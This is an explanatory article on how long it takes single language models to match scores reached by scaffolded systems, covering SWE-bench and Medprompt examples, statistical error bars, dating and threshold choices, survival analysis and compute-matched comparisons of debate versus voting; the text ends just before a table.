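# Measuring how long scaffold gains take to appear in single language models

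## What does it mean for a single model to catch up with a scaffolded system?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in February 2025, fixed 63.2% of the 500 software bugs in a standard test when it ran inside SWE-agent, a program that gave it extra tools for finding and editing code. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, released that May, fixed 64.9% with only a command line and a control program of about a hundred lines.

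A language model takes in text and produces more text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers often add a *scaffold*, which is code outside the model that calls it several times and combines the results, for instance by splitting a task into parts, searching among candidate answers, taking a vote or checking the work. The AlphaCode systems, which entered programming contests, are an extreme case. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), they sampled up to a million candidate programs for one problem, then used a hand-engineered strategy to choose ten to submit. Engineers tend to call the code a *harness* when it mainly supplies tools and a loop for the model to work in.

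Writers use the two words loosely. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, treats them as synonyms and applies them to every fixed part of an agent other than the weights, including the standing instructions and the code that extracts the final answer. Under that definition no model runs without a scaffold, so a comparison needs a minimal scaffold as its baseline.

The baseline is a *single model*, meaning one model that produces one answer in one continuous run, with no outside voting, search or selection. It may use a *minimal tool loop*, the simplest program that lets a model act, see the result and act again. The standard design for this loop is ReAct. The hundred-line program in the opening example, mini-SWE-agent, applies it to software repair. The maintainers of SWE-bench, the collection of real bugs from which the 500 were drawn, run every language model in mini-SWE-agent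 when comparing models rather than whole systems.

Triframe is an example of a scaffold above the floor. Before each action, an advisor plans, several copies of the model propose actions in parallel, and raters compare the proposals to choose the best one. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, uses both Triframe and a plain ReAct loop. By the definitions above, a model in the ReAct loop is a single model, while a model in Triframe is part of a scaffolded system.

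A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. A scaffold's advantage on a benchmark can be measured in two ways. The *score gap* is the difference in score at one date. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compiles a table in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 52.8% of the bugs when run in mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% when run in SWE-agent with tools, a gap of 10.4 percentage points. The *lag* is the difference in dates at one score. For the opening pair it is about three months, counted from one model's release to the other's. The lag would be longer if a system outside the table had reached 63.2% earlier.

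### The lag and its four conditions

Written out, the lag is

L = t(single) − t(scaffold)

where t(scaffold) is the date on which a scaffolded system first reaches a given score and t(single) is the date on which a single model first does so. The formula has a definite value only for a fixed benchmark, a fixed threshold (the score to reach), a fixed budget and a fixed reporting rule. Change any of them and L changes too.

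The lag depends on the threshold chosen. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 72.4% in SWE-agent with tools. The first Anthropic model in the same table to pass that score in the minimal loop is Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with 76.8%. Raising the threshold from 63.2% to 72.4% therefore doubles the lag from three months to six, even with the same benchmark, scaffold and developer. A stronger scaffold sets a higher threshold still. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the best model in a basic ReAct loop with the best externally developed agent of each period on SWE-bench. AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that even the newest models have historically failed to match the previous generation's best agent. Three months is a short lag by that standard, and SWE-agent was probably an easier target than the best agents of the time.

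Scaffolds help more on some benchmarks than on others. On the SWE-bench set, Opus 4.5 scored 77.6% in OpenHands, only 0.8 points higher than in mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler system, so a later model would have almost nothing to make up. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models work through tasks in a command-line environment, Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three harnesses. The median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 13.6 points.

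Whether a model counts as having matched a scaffolded system depends on the budget it is given. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent with extended thinking and 74.4% at a medium reasoning setting, so it meets a 75% threshold only with extended thinking. A METR (2026) taxonomy of ability metrics defines an agent's score as a function of the resources used, whether money, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or time. Each system then has a curve of scores, and a claim that it reached 75% is incomplete without the budget at which it did so.

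Reporting rules can change a score more than any of these. Suppose a model has a 0.3 probability of solving each task on any one attempt, so its expected score with one attempt per task is 30%. If a task instead counts as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The model could therefore meet a 60% threshold today under the five-attempt rule, while under the single-attempt rule it might take years for a successor to meet it.

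Some published comparisons mix scores from different harnesses. In September 2026, many news reports compared the 99.9% that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, with the 7.8% scored by the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which corrected reporting by TNW and other outlets, traced the two scores to different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the harness that gave Sol 7.8%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That is still a very large gain, but the date at which a model matches a score of, say, 90% depends on which harness one accepts.

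### What sets the length of the lag

A simple approximation links the lag to the score gap. Let Δ be the scaffold's advantage in points over the best single model on the day the scaffolded system reaches the threshold, and let s be the rate, in points a month, at which single models improve on the benchmark. The best single model starts Δ points below the threshold and after L months has gained sL points. It draws level when sL = Δ, so

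L ≈ Δ/s

If a scaffold adds 12 points and single models gain 1.5 points a month, the lag is 8 months. If models instead gain 3 points a month, the lag falls to 4 months, even though the scaffold still adds 12 points and models have become no better at absorbing what it does. A shrinking lag is therefore weak evidence that models are absorbing what scaffolds do, because faster progress of any kind would also shrink it.

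Real figures roughly fit the approximation. Anthropic's models gained 24 points in mini-SWE-agent over the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, or about 2.7 points a month. At that rate, SWE-agent's 10.4-point advantage implies a lag of 3.9 months (4.3 using the medium-reasoning score for Opus 4.5). The observed lag was just under three months. It was shorter because models improve in jumps, and Sonnet 4 alone added 12.1 points, more than the 10.4 needed to catch up.

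The formula also assumes that s stays constant, which fails near the top of a benchmark, where few unsolved tasks remain and some of those may be faulty. It requires a positive Δ as well, because there is no lag to measure if a scaffold adds nothing to a given model. When METR compared Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, with plain ReAct, both running Opus 4.5, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of resampled versions of the data, so neither was clearly better. Preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in the more elaborate Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

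### How a scaffold's gains can end up in the weights

The most direct way to help a single model catch up is to fine-tune it (train it further) on the scaffold's outputs. A developer runs the scaffold on many problems, keeps the transcripts or the answers, and trains one model to produce them unaided. Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AgentArk*, did this with debate among several agents, which raises accuracy on reasoning problems but multiplies the computation needed for each answer. Their method moves that computation from use to training, and they report that the resulting single model keeps much of the debaters' ability to reason and correct themselves.

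A single model can also catch up through reinforcement learning, without a scaffold to copy. The developer rewards correct final answers and leaves the amount of intermediate reasoning up to the model. OpenAI's researchers describe how o1 learned in this way to catch its errors, break tasks into parts and try another approach when one failed, all of which scaffolds had done from outside the model. Its successor, o3, outscored o1-ioi, a system with a hand-built selection pipeline. Although nobody had programmed it to do so, o3 wrote slow but simple programs and checked its faster solutions against them.

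A model can also catch up through general improvement. More training compute and better data raise scores on most tasks, so a model can pass an old scaffolded score without learning anything like the scaffold's procedure. This may explain much of the catching up. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) cites earlier experiments on ARC-AGI-3 in which gains from a more capable model, or from more reasoning effort, often exceeded the differences between agent designs. The paper adds that this does not establish that scaffolding will become irrelevant.

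The lag alone does not show which of these routes was taken, since all of them end with a single model at the threshold. Running the new model in the old scaffold helps distinguish them. If training has absorbed what the scaffold did, the scaffold should now add little. SWE-agent with tools added 10.4 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score and 7.5 points to Sonnet 4's. The smaller gain may not reflect partial absorption, because Sonnet 4 also left fewer bugs for a scaffold to fix. The scaffold's gain was equivalent to 22% of the bugs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to fix in the minimal loop, and 21% of those that Sonnet 4 failed to fix. These figures suggest that Sonnet 4 overtook its predecessor's scaffolded score mostly by being a better model, and that the scaffold remained about as useful as before. This is a hint at most, because the comparison covers only two models and Guo and colleagues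 caution that the settings behind their table do not always align.

AISI had better data but faced the same ambiguity. The best scaffolds' advantage over minimal loops in average success rate peaked at almost 40% in late 2024 and has since shown signs of shrinking. AISI could not determine whether scaffolds had become less effective, scores were nearing the benchmark's maximum, or builders had not yet adapted their scaffolds to the newest models.

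### Which systems count as a single model

A reasoning model, such as o1, counts as a single model however long its chain of thought, and the whole chain counts against its budget. These models write a chain of thought before they answer, sometimes many thousands of words long. The chain could be called a scaffold, since it contains the same planning, checking and backtracking. But a model that had absorbed a scaffold would carry out those steps in its chain of thought, so a definition that excluded reasoning models would rule out most catching-up.

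Some commercial products sample in parallel behind one interface. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes Deep Think as generating many ideas at once and revising or combining them before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, in a setting that uses parallel computation when answering. Although the customer sees only one question and one answer, both products count as scaffolded systems because they run several lines of work in parallel and merge them. The rule may misclassify a product, since outsiders cannot see whether ordinary code or a trained habit of the model does the merging. Such an error is cautious because it can only delay the date of a match.

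A model that calls tools within its own run counts as a single model, provided that it has no tool the scaffolded system lacked. Otherwise a search engine or a code interpreter might be responsible for the match. OpenAI trained o1, for example, to write and run code in the middle of a single attempt, so it can test a program, read the error and fix it without a scaffold directing the process. The opening pair meets the condition on tools, since Sonnet 4 had fewer than the system it matched. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, is stricter for its older grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It gives models no harness and no tools on their side of the connection, and it declares any exception.

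Agent tasks can't be tested without a scaffold, because a model needs a loop to carry out its actions when it repairs a repository or plays a game. ARC Prize therefore treats the available actions in ARC-AGI-3 as part of the task. It is harder to decide how much memory the loop should provide. The official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the history instead raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its argument is reasonable, since it trains and sells its models with these settings on, and neither setting adds voting, search or selection. ARC Prize argues that the plainer loop makes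 scores comparable, because every developer's model has the same interface and must decide what to write down. The foundation now publishes both results under separate labels. For Astra at its maximum reasoning setting, they were 62.7% and 98.6%.

For agent tasks, a model counts as a single model if it runs in the simplest loop that the benchmark's maintainers use for all models, such as mini-SWE-agent for SWE-bench or the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3. A score achieved with a developer's own memory system gets a separate date, and the two dates are never used to calculate the same lag.

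## How do the choice of benchmark, threshold and date change the lag?

Multiple-choice exams avoid the problem with agent loops, because a model can answer with a single letter and needs no tools. Microsoft researchers built a scaffold called Medprompt around GPT-4 and tested it on medical exam questions, and a year later much the same team tested single models on the same benchmarks.

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes how the scaffold works. GPT-4 first answers every question in a training set and writes out its reasoning, and the scaffold discards the questions GPT-4 gets wrong. For each test question, the scaffold finds the five remaining training questions with the closest embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and adds them to the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. It then runs the prompt five times,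 shuffling the answer options each time because GPT-4 tends to favour certain positions, and submits the most common answer.

On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Medprompt scored 90.2%, while GPT-4 with five example questions and no vote scored 81.4%. The team held out a fifth of each benchmark while designing the prompts. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on that fifth and 90.6% on the rest, so tuning the scaffold on the test probably didn't raise the threshold much.

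### One scaffold, several lags

*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on the same benchmarks without the scaffold. It added JMLE-2024, a set of 275 questions from Japan's February 2024 licensing exam, because the models might have been trained on the older questions. The table shows the results on three benchmarks, with lags counted from Medprompt's publication in November 2023. Clinical Knowledge is one part of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects.

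| Benchmark | Questions | Medprompt (GPT-4 Turbo) | GPT-4o, asked directly | o1-preview, asked directly | Apparent lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 90.2% | 84.4% | 96.0% | 10 months |
| JMLE-2024 | 275 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% | 6 or 9 months |
| MMLU Clinical Knowledge | 265 | 95.8% | 89.1% | 93.6% | more than 10 months |

On MedQA, GPT-4o scored below Medprompt, while o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, easily beat Medprompt. On the Japanese exam, GPT-4o matched Medprompt, so the lag is 6 months if it ends at GPT-4o's first release in May 2024, or 9 months if it ends at the August version that the team tested. Neither model reached Medprompt's score on Clinical Knowledge, so that lag has only a lower bound. On five of the paper's six other benchmarks, o1-preview beat Medprompt and GPT-4o didn't. On the sixth, MMLU Professional Medicine, GPT-4o was already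 ahead, by 97.4% to 95.2%.

The scaffold, the models and the researchers are the same in every row. Depending on which row they chose, a writer could report that single models took six months to catch up or that they had not caught up at all.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions its designers could have asked. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

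SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. For Medprompt that means about ±1.6 points on MedQA and ±3.1 points on the Japanese exam. A comparison involves two uncertain scores, so the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is larger than either.

Each system got 255 of the 275 questions right on the Japanese exam, and the interval around that zero difference runs from −4.3 to +4.3 points. Dividing those points by the rate of progress converts them into months. On MedQA, models asked directly gained 5.5 points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or about 0.4 points a month. If scores on the Japanese exam rose as slowly, 4.3 points would equal 11 months of progress, and the choice between a lag of 6 months and one of 9 would hardly matter.

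The Clinical Knowledge result is no more certain. o1-preview scored 2.2 points, or six questions, below Medprompt, but the 95% margin on the difference is ±3.8 points, so the data don't show that o1-preview was worse.

Only the MedQA result holds up, with o1-preview 5.8 points (±2.0) ahead of Medprompt and GPT-4o 5.8 points (±2.6) behind it. o1-preview also beat Medprompt on the Japanese exam by 5.5 points (±3.5), so both benchmarks support the claim that a single model had caught up within 10 months.

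Results for each question would narrow these margins. When two systems answer the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. Hard questions tend to be hard for both systems, so much of the noise cancels. The published totals don't allow that calculation, but if the two systems' results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin on Clinical Knowledge would fall from 3.8 points to about 2.7, which is still more than the 2.2-point gap.

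Miller also calculates that, on assumptions he calls reasonable, a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a true difference of 3 points four times out of five. By the same formula, the smallest difference MedQA can detect that often is about 2.6 points, and for an exam of 275 questions it is about 5.6 points.

A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so Nori and colleagues ran o1-preview three times on each test. Repeated runs average out that variation, but not the variation that comes from which questions the benchmark happens to contain. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, reruns can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. The remaining third matters for claims about medical questions in general, but not for whether a model matched a scaffold on these exact 1,273 questions.

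### The same model with a different prompt

Sampling error did not change the MedQA lag of 10 months, but a different prompt may shorten it. The template that Nori and colleagues used for direct questions ended with "Answer" and an open bracket, so GPT-4o had to name a letter without reasoning first. But o1-preview could still reason, because it does so privately before it replies, whatever the template.

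In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026) later asked GPT-4o to think step by step, let it write out its reasoning, and then sent a fixed second message asking for the letter of its answer. They used no retrieved examples and no voting, so GPT-4o still counts as a single model. It scored 91.0% on MedQA, 6.6 points higher than when it had to answer immediately and 0.8 points higher than Medprompt.

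The MedQA lag is best read as at most 10 months, because a single model had certainly matched Medprompt by September 2024. The lag was 6 months if the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in May 2024 would also have matched Medprompt. That is uncertain because OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times under the same name.

The retest also covers Clinical Knowledge. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 95.1%, two questions short of Medprompt. Taken at face value, those scores put the lag at more than 21 months, but their error bars are too wide to tell the two systems apart.

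### Which date goes with each score

The lag depends on which dates are used. A result can be dated by its experiment, its preprint or any later confirmation, and a model by its announcement, its release or a later version. GPT-4o has at least five possible dates. The software developer Willison (2024) thought it was the unnamed chatbot that had appeared for some weeks in Chat Arena, a site where people compare models. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) announced it on 13 May. Nori and colleagues tested the August version and published in November. A paper by Florea and colleagues, dated March 2026, gives it a MedQA score above Medprompt's. The MedQA lag, counted from November 2023, is 6 months if it ends at the announcement and 28 months if it ends at the date of that paper.

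The size of the error is easy to write down. Let d be the delay between the moment a system could first have reached the score and the date that the analyst uses for it. Then

measured lag = true lag + d(single) − d(scaffold)

If the scaffold and the single model are dated the same way, the delays roughly cancel. Dating the scaffold by its preprint and the model by an independent test makes the lag too long. Dating the scaffold by an independent test and the model by its company's announcement makes the lag too short, and can make it negative. Some mixing is hard to avoid because academic scaffolds usually have preprint dates and commercial models usually have release dates.

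The Japanese exam was not held until three months after Medprompt's publication, so no system could have scored 92.7% on it in November 2023. The lag to GPT-4o's release is three months if counted from the exam and zero if counted from the experiments, which the team reported together. November is still the better starting point for comparing abilities, because both the scaffold and GPT-4 Turbo existed by then.

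A workable rule is to date each system from the day outsiders could first run it in the form tested. For a scaffold, that is the publication of the method or the release of the model inside it, whichever came later. For a single model, it is the release of the tested version. Under this rule, the lag on the Japanese exam is at most 9 months, and it would be at most 6 if someone tested the May version and it scored just as well.

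When a scaffold moves to a new model, raising the threshold to match its new score can shorten the lag. Nori and colleagues also ran GPT-4o inside Medprompt and got about 92% on MedQA. Outsiders could have assembled that system in August 2024, and o1-preview passed its score in September. Raising the threshold by two points therefore cuts the lag from 10 months to one. With SWE-agent, a higher threshold doubled the lag. Whether the lag shrinks or grows depends on how soon a stronger single model follows the scaffold's latest upgrade, so an analyst who chooses the threshold after seeing the releases can get almost any lag.

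### When a score counts as a match

The simplest rule, first crossing, dates the match to when a single model's score first equals or exceeds the scaffold's. By this rule, GPT-4o matched Medprompt on MedQA as soon as it was allowed to reason, scoring 91.0% to Medprompt's 90.2%.

A model can cross the threshold by luck, which makes the lag to the first crossing look shorter. Suppose a model's true ability is one point below Medprompt's score. On 1,273 questions, the standard error of the model's score is about 0.9 points, so it has about a one-in-eight chance of crossing anyway. If five such models take the test and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is nearly a half. Testing more models therefore tends to make the first crossing earlier. Luck can also raise the threshold, because researchers publicise a scaffold when it sets a record, and a record score is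 more likely to be a lucky one. A higher threshold makes the lag longer, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

Close calls like this are common. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, re-analyses a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

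Under a stricter rule, a match counts only when the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above zero. GPT-4o fails because its lead of 0.8 points has a margin of ±2.3. o1-preview passes, which makes the lag 10 months. This rule guards against luck, but it produces longer lags on short benchmarks, where a model needs a larger lead to count. With only 275 questions, a model must beat the scaffold by about 4 points.

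That rule tests whether a model has overtaken the scaffold, rather than just matched it. A test for a match would allow a small shortfall, say 2 points, and require 95% confidence that the model trails by no more than that. GPT-4o passes on MedQA, where the interval runs from −1.4 to +3.1, but the tie on the Japanese exam fails because its interval extends down to −4.3. The test for a match is probably the best rule for measuring a lag, provided the analyst sets the allowance before looking at the scores.

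Fitting a trend avoids relying on any single result. The analyst fits a line to single models' scores by release date and finds when it crosses the threshold. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 78.9% on MedQA when asked directly, GPT-4o (assuming the May 2024 release) scored 84.4%, and o1-preview (September 2024) scored 96.0%. The best-fitting line rises by 0.8 points a month and crosses 90.2% in late June 2024, a month in which none of the three models was released. This gives a lag of about 7 months.

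The line is also sensitive to which scores are available. An analyst in the summer of 2024 would have had only the first two points, and a line through them doesn't reach 90.2% until August 2025, which gives a lag of 21 months. The analyst couldn't have predicted from those two scores that a model trained to reason would gain 11.6 points in four months. A fitted trend is more useful when there are dozens of models and progress is fairly even.

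### Matches that nobody has seen yet

Taken at face value, the Clinical Knowledge row gives a *censored* lag, meaning we know only a bound on it. A lag is censored if no match has happened by the time the analyst stops looking, or if the match happened between two observations. Such gaps occur because researchers can test only the models that companies release, and usually test only some of those. If the last tested model to fall short came out in May and the first to pass came out in September, an untested model from the summer could have matched first.

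Some scaffold scores will never have a matching single-model score. Researchers may abandon the benchmark, or the scaffold's score may depend on something that a single model can't reproduce, such as a lucky run or access to a database.

Leaving out records that no single model has matched yet biases the average lag downwards, because the longest lags are the most likely to be unfinished when observation ends. Suppose six scaffolds each set a record. Single models matched three of the records, after 4, 8 and 12 months. The other three were still unmatched when observation ended, 6, 10 and 20 months after they were set. The completed lags average 8 months, but one of the other records had already gone unmatched for 20.

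Survival analysis can include scaffolds that have not yet been matched. For each month in which a match occurred, the Kaplan–Meier method calculates what share of the scaffolds still under observation stayed unmatched, then multiplies these shares together.

| Months since the record | Still under observation | Matched | Estimated share unmatched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
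| 8 | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 63% × 1/2 = 31% |

The scaffold that left observation after 6 months counts among the six scaffolds under observation at month 4 but is excluded from the count at month 8. Including it until it left uses the fact that it went unmatched for at least 6 months. The share of scaffolds still unmatched falls below half at month 12, so the median lag is 12 months, compared with 8 months for the completed cases alone.

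The same calculation, applied to the nine medical benchmarks with the August date for GPT-4o, gives a median lag of 10 months. Two lags ended at 9 months, six ended at 10, and one continued. The evidence for this median is weaker than the number of benchmarks suggests, because two model releases ended all eight completed lags, and o1-preview alone ended six. Kaplan–Meier estimates can handle lags that end together, but the usual error bars assume that cases are independent, and results from the same two models on nine exams are not.

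The method also requires that the reason a case stops being tracked is unrelated to how long its lag would have been. Benchmarks may often break this condition. If researchers stop running a benchmark because the newest models all score about the same, the scaffold scores still unmatched are disproportionately those near the maximum, which single models would have had the most trouble reaching.

### Why lags near the ceiling mean little

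Nori and colleagues suggest that o1-preview, at 96.0%, might already have reached the highest score that MedQA's flawed questions allow. They cite an analysis by Google researchers, who found wrong labels, missing information or ambiguity in a small but notable share of the questions. The later retest fits this suggestion, since GPT-5 came out 11 months after o1-preview and scored 95.8%.

When scores are close to a benchmark's ceiling, the rate of progress s is about zero, so the approximation L ≈ Δ/s gives an enormous lag for any positive advantage Δ. A scaffold that scored 97% on MedQA in 2024 might stay unmatched for years. The delay would be due to errors in the answer key, and greater medical knowledge in later models would not shorten it.

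Matches can also be meaningless when scores are near a benchmark's ceiling. On MMLU's 100-question Medical Genetics test, Medprompt got 98 right and o1-preview got 99. Two more wrong answers from o1-preview would have turned a 10-month lag into no match.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest anyone has observed. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, it calls the benchmark *stagnant*. Matching human performance doesn't amount to saturation, because models may still differ above that level. This distinction helps to decide when to stop measuring a lag. A future model could still clearly exceed an old scaffold's score on a stagnant benchmark, which would date the end of the lag. Once a benchmark is saturated, neither waiting longer nor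 adding similar questions will help.

MedXpertQA, a newer set of specialist-level problems, is a harder exam that still leaves models plenty of room to improve. On its text reasoning questions, Florea and colleagues measured 30.6% for GPT-4o and 57.0% for GPT-5, a gain of about 1.8 points a month between the two models' releases. At that rate, a scaffold that added 10 points to GPT-4o's score would have an expected lag of five to six months.

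## How much compute should each side be allowed?

Medprompt ran GPT-4 five times on every exam question. o1-preview ran once per question, but it could write long private reasoning before answering. The two had no common compute budget, so the 10-month lag on MedQA does not show how long single models took to match Medprompt with the same amount of compute.

A common budget can equalize any of several resources. In a debate among five copies of one model, for example, each copy answers a question, reads the other four answers and then answers again. If the question is 200 tokens long and each answer is 800, the ten calls produce 8,000 output tokens. They take 18,000 input tokens, because all ten include the question and the five second-round calls each include four answers. The table shows how much a competing method may use if it must match the debate on one resource at a time. That method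 is either a vote among separate answers, which is itself a simple scaffold, or a single model reasoning in one continuous run.

| Resource held equal | Vote among separate answers | One continuous run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5 answers | impossible, since one run is one sample |
| Thinking tokens (all written tokens here) | 10 answers | 8,000 tokens written |
| All tokens, read and written | 26 answers | 25,800 tokens written |
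| Dollars | about 14 answers | about 11,600 tokens written |
| Elapsed time | any number, each up to 1,600 tokens | 1,600 tokens written |
| None | as many as help | as long as helps |

The dollar row assumes that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. The elapsed-time row assumes that calls within a round run simultaneously and that reading input takes almost no time.

A comparison is *sample-matched* if both sides get the same number of independent attempts, regardless of the resources each attempt uses. It is *compute-matched* if both sides get the same budget of a declared resource, such as tokens or dollars. The choice of resource matters a great deal, since the single model in the table is allowed to write 16 times as much under equal tokens as under equal elapsed time.

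The right rule depends on the purpose of the comparison. Giving both sides the same number of samples shows whether the five copies benefit from reading one another's work or only from there being five of them. Matching dollars or elapsed time is useful to people who have to pay or wait for the answers. Removing the limit shows the most a model can do, which is what matters in tests for dangerous abilities. Matching tokens comes closest to matching computation, provided both sides use the same model. But measuring a lag usually means comparing an older model inside a scaffold with a newer model alone, and the newer model may use more or less computation per token. Matching dollar cost partly corrects for this difference, though prices also change for reasons unrelated to scaffolds.

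### When a gain counts

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a method for making these comparisons called Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation. Researchers record six resources for each system: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools such as a compiler or an answer checker. They never add the six together, because seconds, for example, can't be converted into samples. Before looking at any scores, they declare which resources they will match across systems.

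A scaffold shows a gain only if it beats a baseline that had at least as much of every declared resource. A gain is ruled out if any baseline scored at least as well while using no more of any declared resource. All other results are undetermined. Suppose the debate above beats a vote of five answers, which uses 5,000 tokens. The debate's lead may come from its 21,000 extra tokens, so the result doesn't show that debating helps. If the vote wins, a shortage of tokens can't explain the debate's loss.

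The framework includes a formula for the number of single samples that use as many tokens as one debate. With K agents and T rounds, it is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. The term KT counts the calls. In every round after the opening one, each of the K agents also reads K − 1 answers, and r converts each answer into a fraction of a sample. In the example, r is 800/1,000, or 0.8, so five agents and two rounds give 10 + 20 × 0.8 = 26 samples. If the question were long and the answers short, with r at 0.2, the debate would equal only 14 samples. The formula assumes that agents see only the previous round. If they reread the whole debate every time, the cost grows with the square of the number of rounds.

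Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) provide a good case for the rule in *Debate or Vote*. They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven benchmarks covering subjects from arithmetic to medicine. Averaged over the 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single answer scored 67.0% and a debate among five copies scored 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a plain vote among the five copies' opening answers, before any copy had read another's, scored 74.7%.

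That vote is part of the debate, so it can't have used more of any resource, and its higher average score rules out an average gain from debating. On individual benchmarks, the results are mixed. The vote did at least as well in eight of the 14 combinations, and the debate was ahead in the other six. Those six are inconclusive because the vote used far fewer tokens. Choi and colleagues count two rounds of debate after the opening answers, which makes three in the formula, so at r = 0.8 a fair comparison would need a vote of 47 answers instead of five. Without the arithmetic questions, the debate's average deficit shrinks from 3.1 points to about 1.2.

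Giving the debate more compute didn't help. With five rounds instead of two, its average fell from 71.5% to 69.1%, although its compute, by the formula, rose from 47 samples to 110. Choi and colleagues explain why discussion may add nothing on average. They model a debater's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The debater answers by drawing a ball, and each answer it reads adds a ball of that colour. If the debaters start with the same mix, the added balls match that mix on average, so the expected share of the correct colour never changes. The urn model leaves out the possibility that a real model might recognise a good argument and give it extra weight. Choi and colleagues did improve their debates by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

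On these benchmarks, most of the scaffold's advantage came from taking several answers, and very little came from discussion. The lag for a single model is still not zero, because a vote of five beat one answer by 7.6 points and a later model would have to make up that difference in one run.

### How often the gain disappears

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems. Five compared the agents with both a sampled baseline, such as a vote, and one greedy pass, in which a model answers once and always picks its most probable next token. The agents beat the greedy pass in 123 comparisons. In 53 of those, or 43%, they did no better than the sampled baseline.

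The audit is more useful as a warning about weak baselines than as an estimate of how often they mislead. By the preprint's calculation, only 15 of the 53 lost gains were larger than sampling error would explain, so most of them were already doubtful. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. However, the 70 gains that remained are not all genuine, because many of the sampled baselines used fewer resources than the agents. The agents were ahead of an adequate baseline in 51 of the 516 configurations and not ahead in 356, and the comparison was undetermined in the other 109.

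The preprint adds an experiment with measured token counts. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam collection. They scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% using 13,982. The 95% interval for the debate's advantage runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so a small benefit remains possible. Llama 3.1 8B is also far weaker than current models.

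Debate did beat voting when each agent saw only part of the evidence. With almost the same number of tokens, the debaters scored 18.2% and a vote of 30 separate answers scored 1.0%. Both did worse than random guessing, which would score 25%, because the part of the evidence that every agent saw pointed to a wrong answer. One greedy pass with all the evidence scored 92.5% and used only 777 tokens. A scaffold that divides up the evidence may gain a lot from communication, but the single model should see all the evidence if it fits in one prompt.

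### When one long run does as well

The votes in these comparisons are still scaffolds. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares scaffolds with one continuous run. It tests four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks that require linking several facts.

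Every system had the same cap on thinking tokens, which ranged from 100 to 10,000 per question. The single model could use its full budget in one run, while the scaffolds divided theirs among several calls. In the sequential scaffold, a planner broke the question into steps, each worker received an equal share of the budget and passed its result on, and a final call wrote the answer. Of the other four scaffolds, one solved subtasks in parallel, one gave workers different roles, one held a debate, and one had a judge choose among several answers.

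The table averages accuracy over the eight combinations of model and benchmark. For each budget, it shows the scaffold that scored best, which slightly favours the scaffolds.

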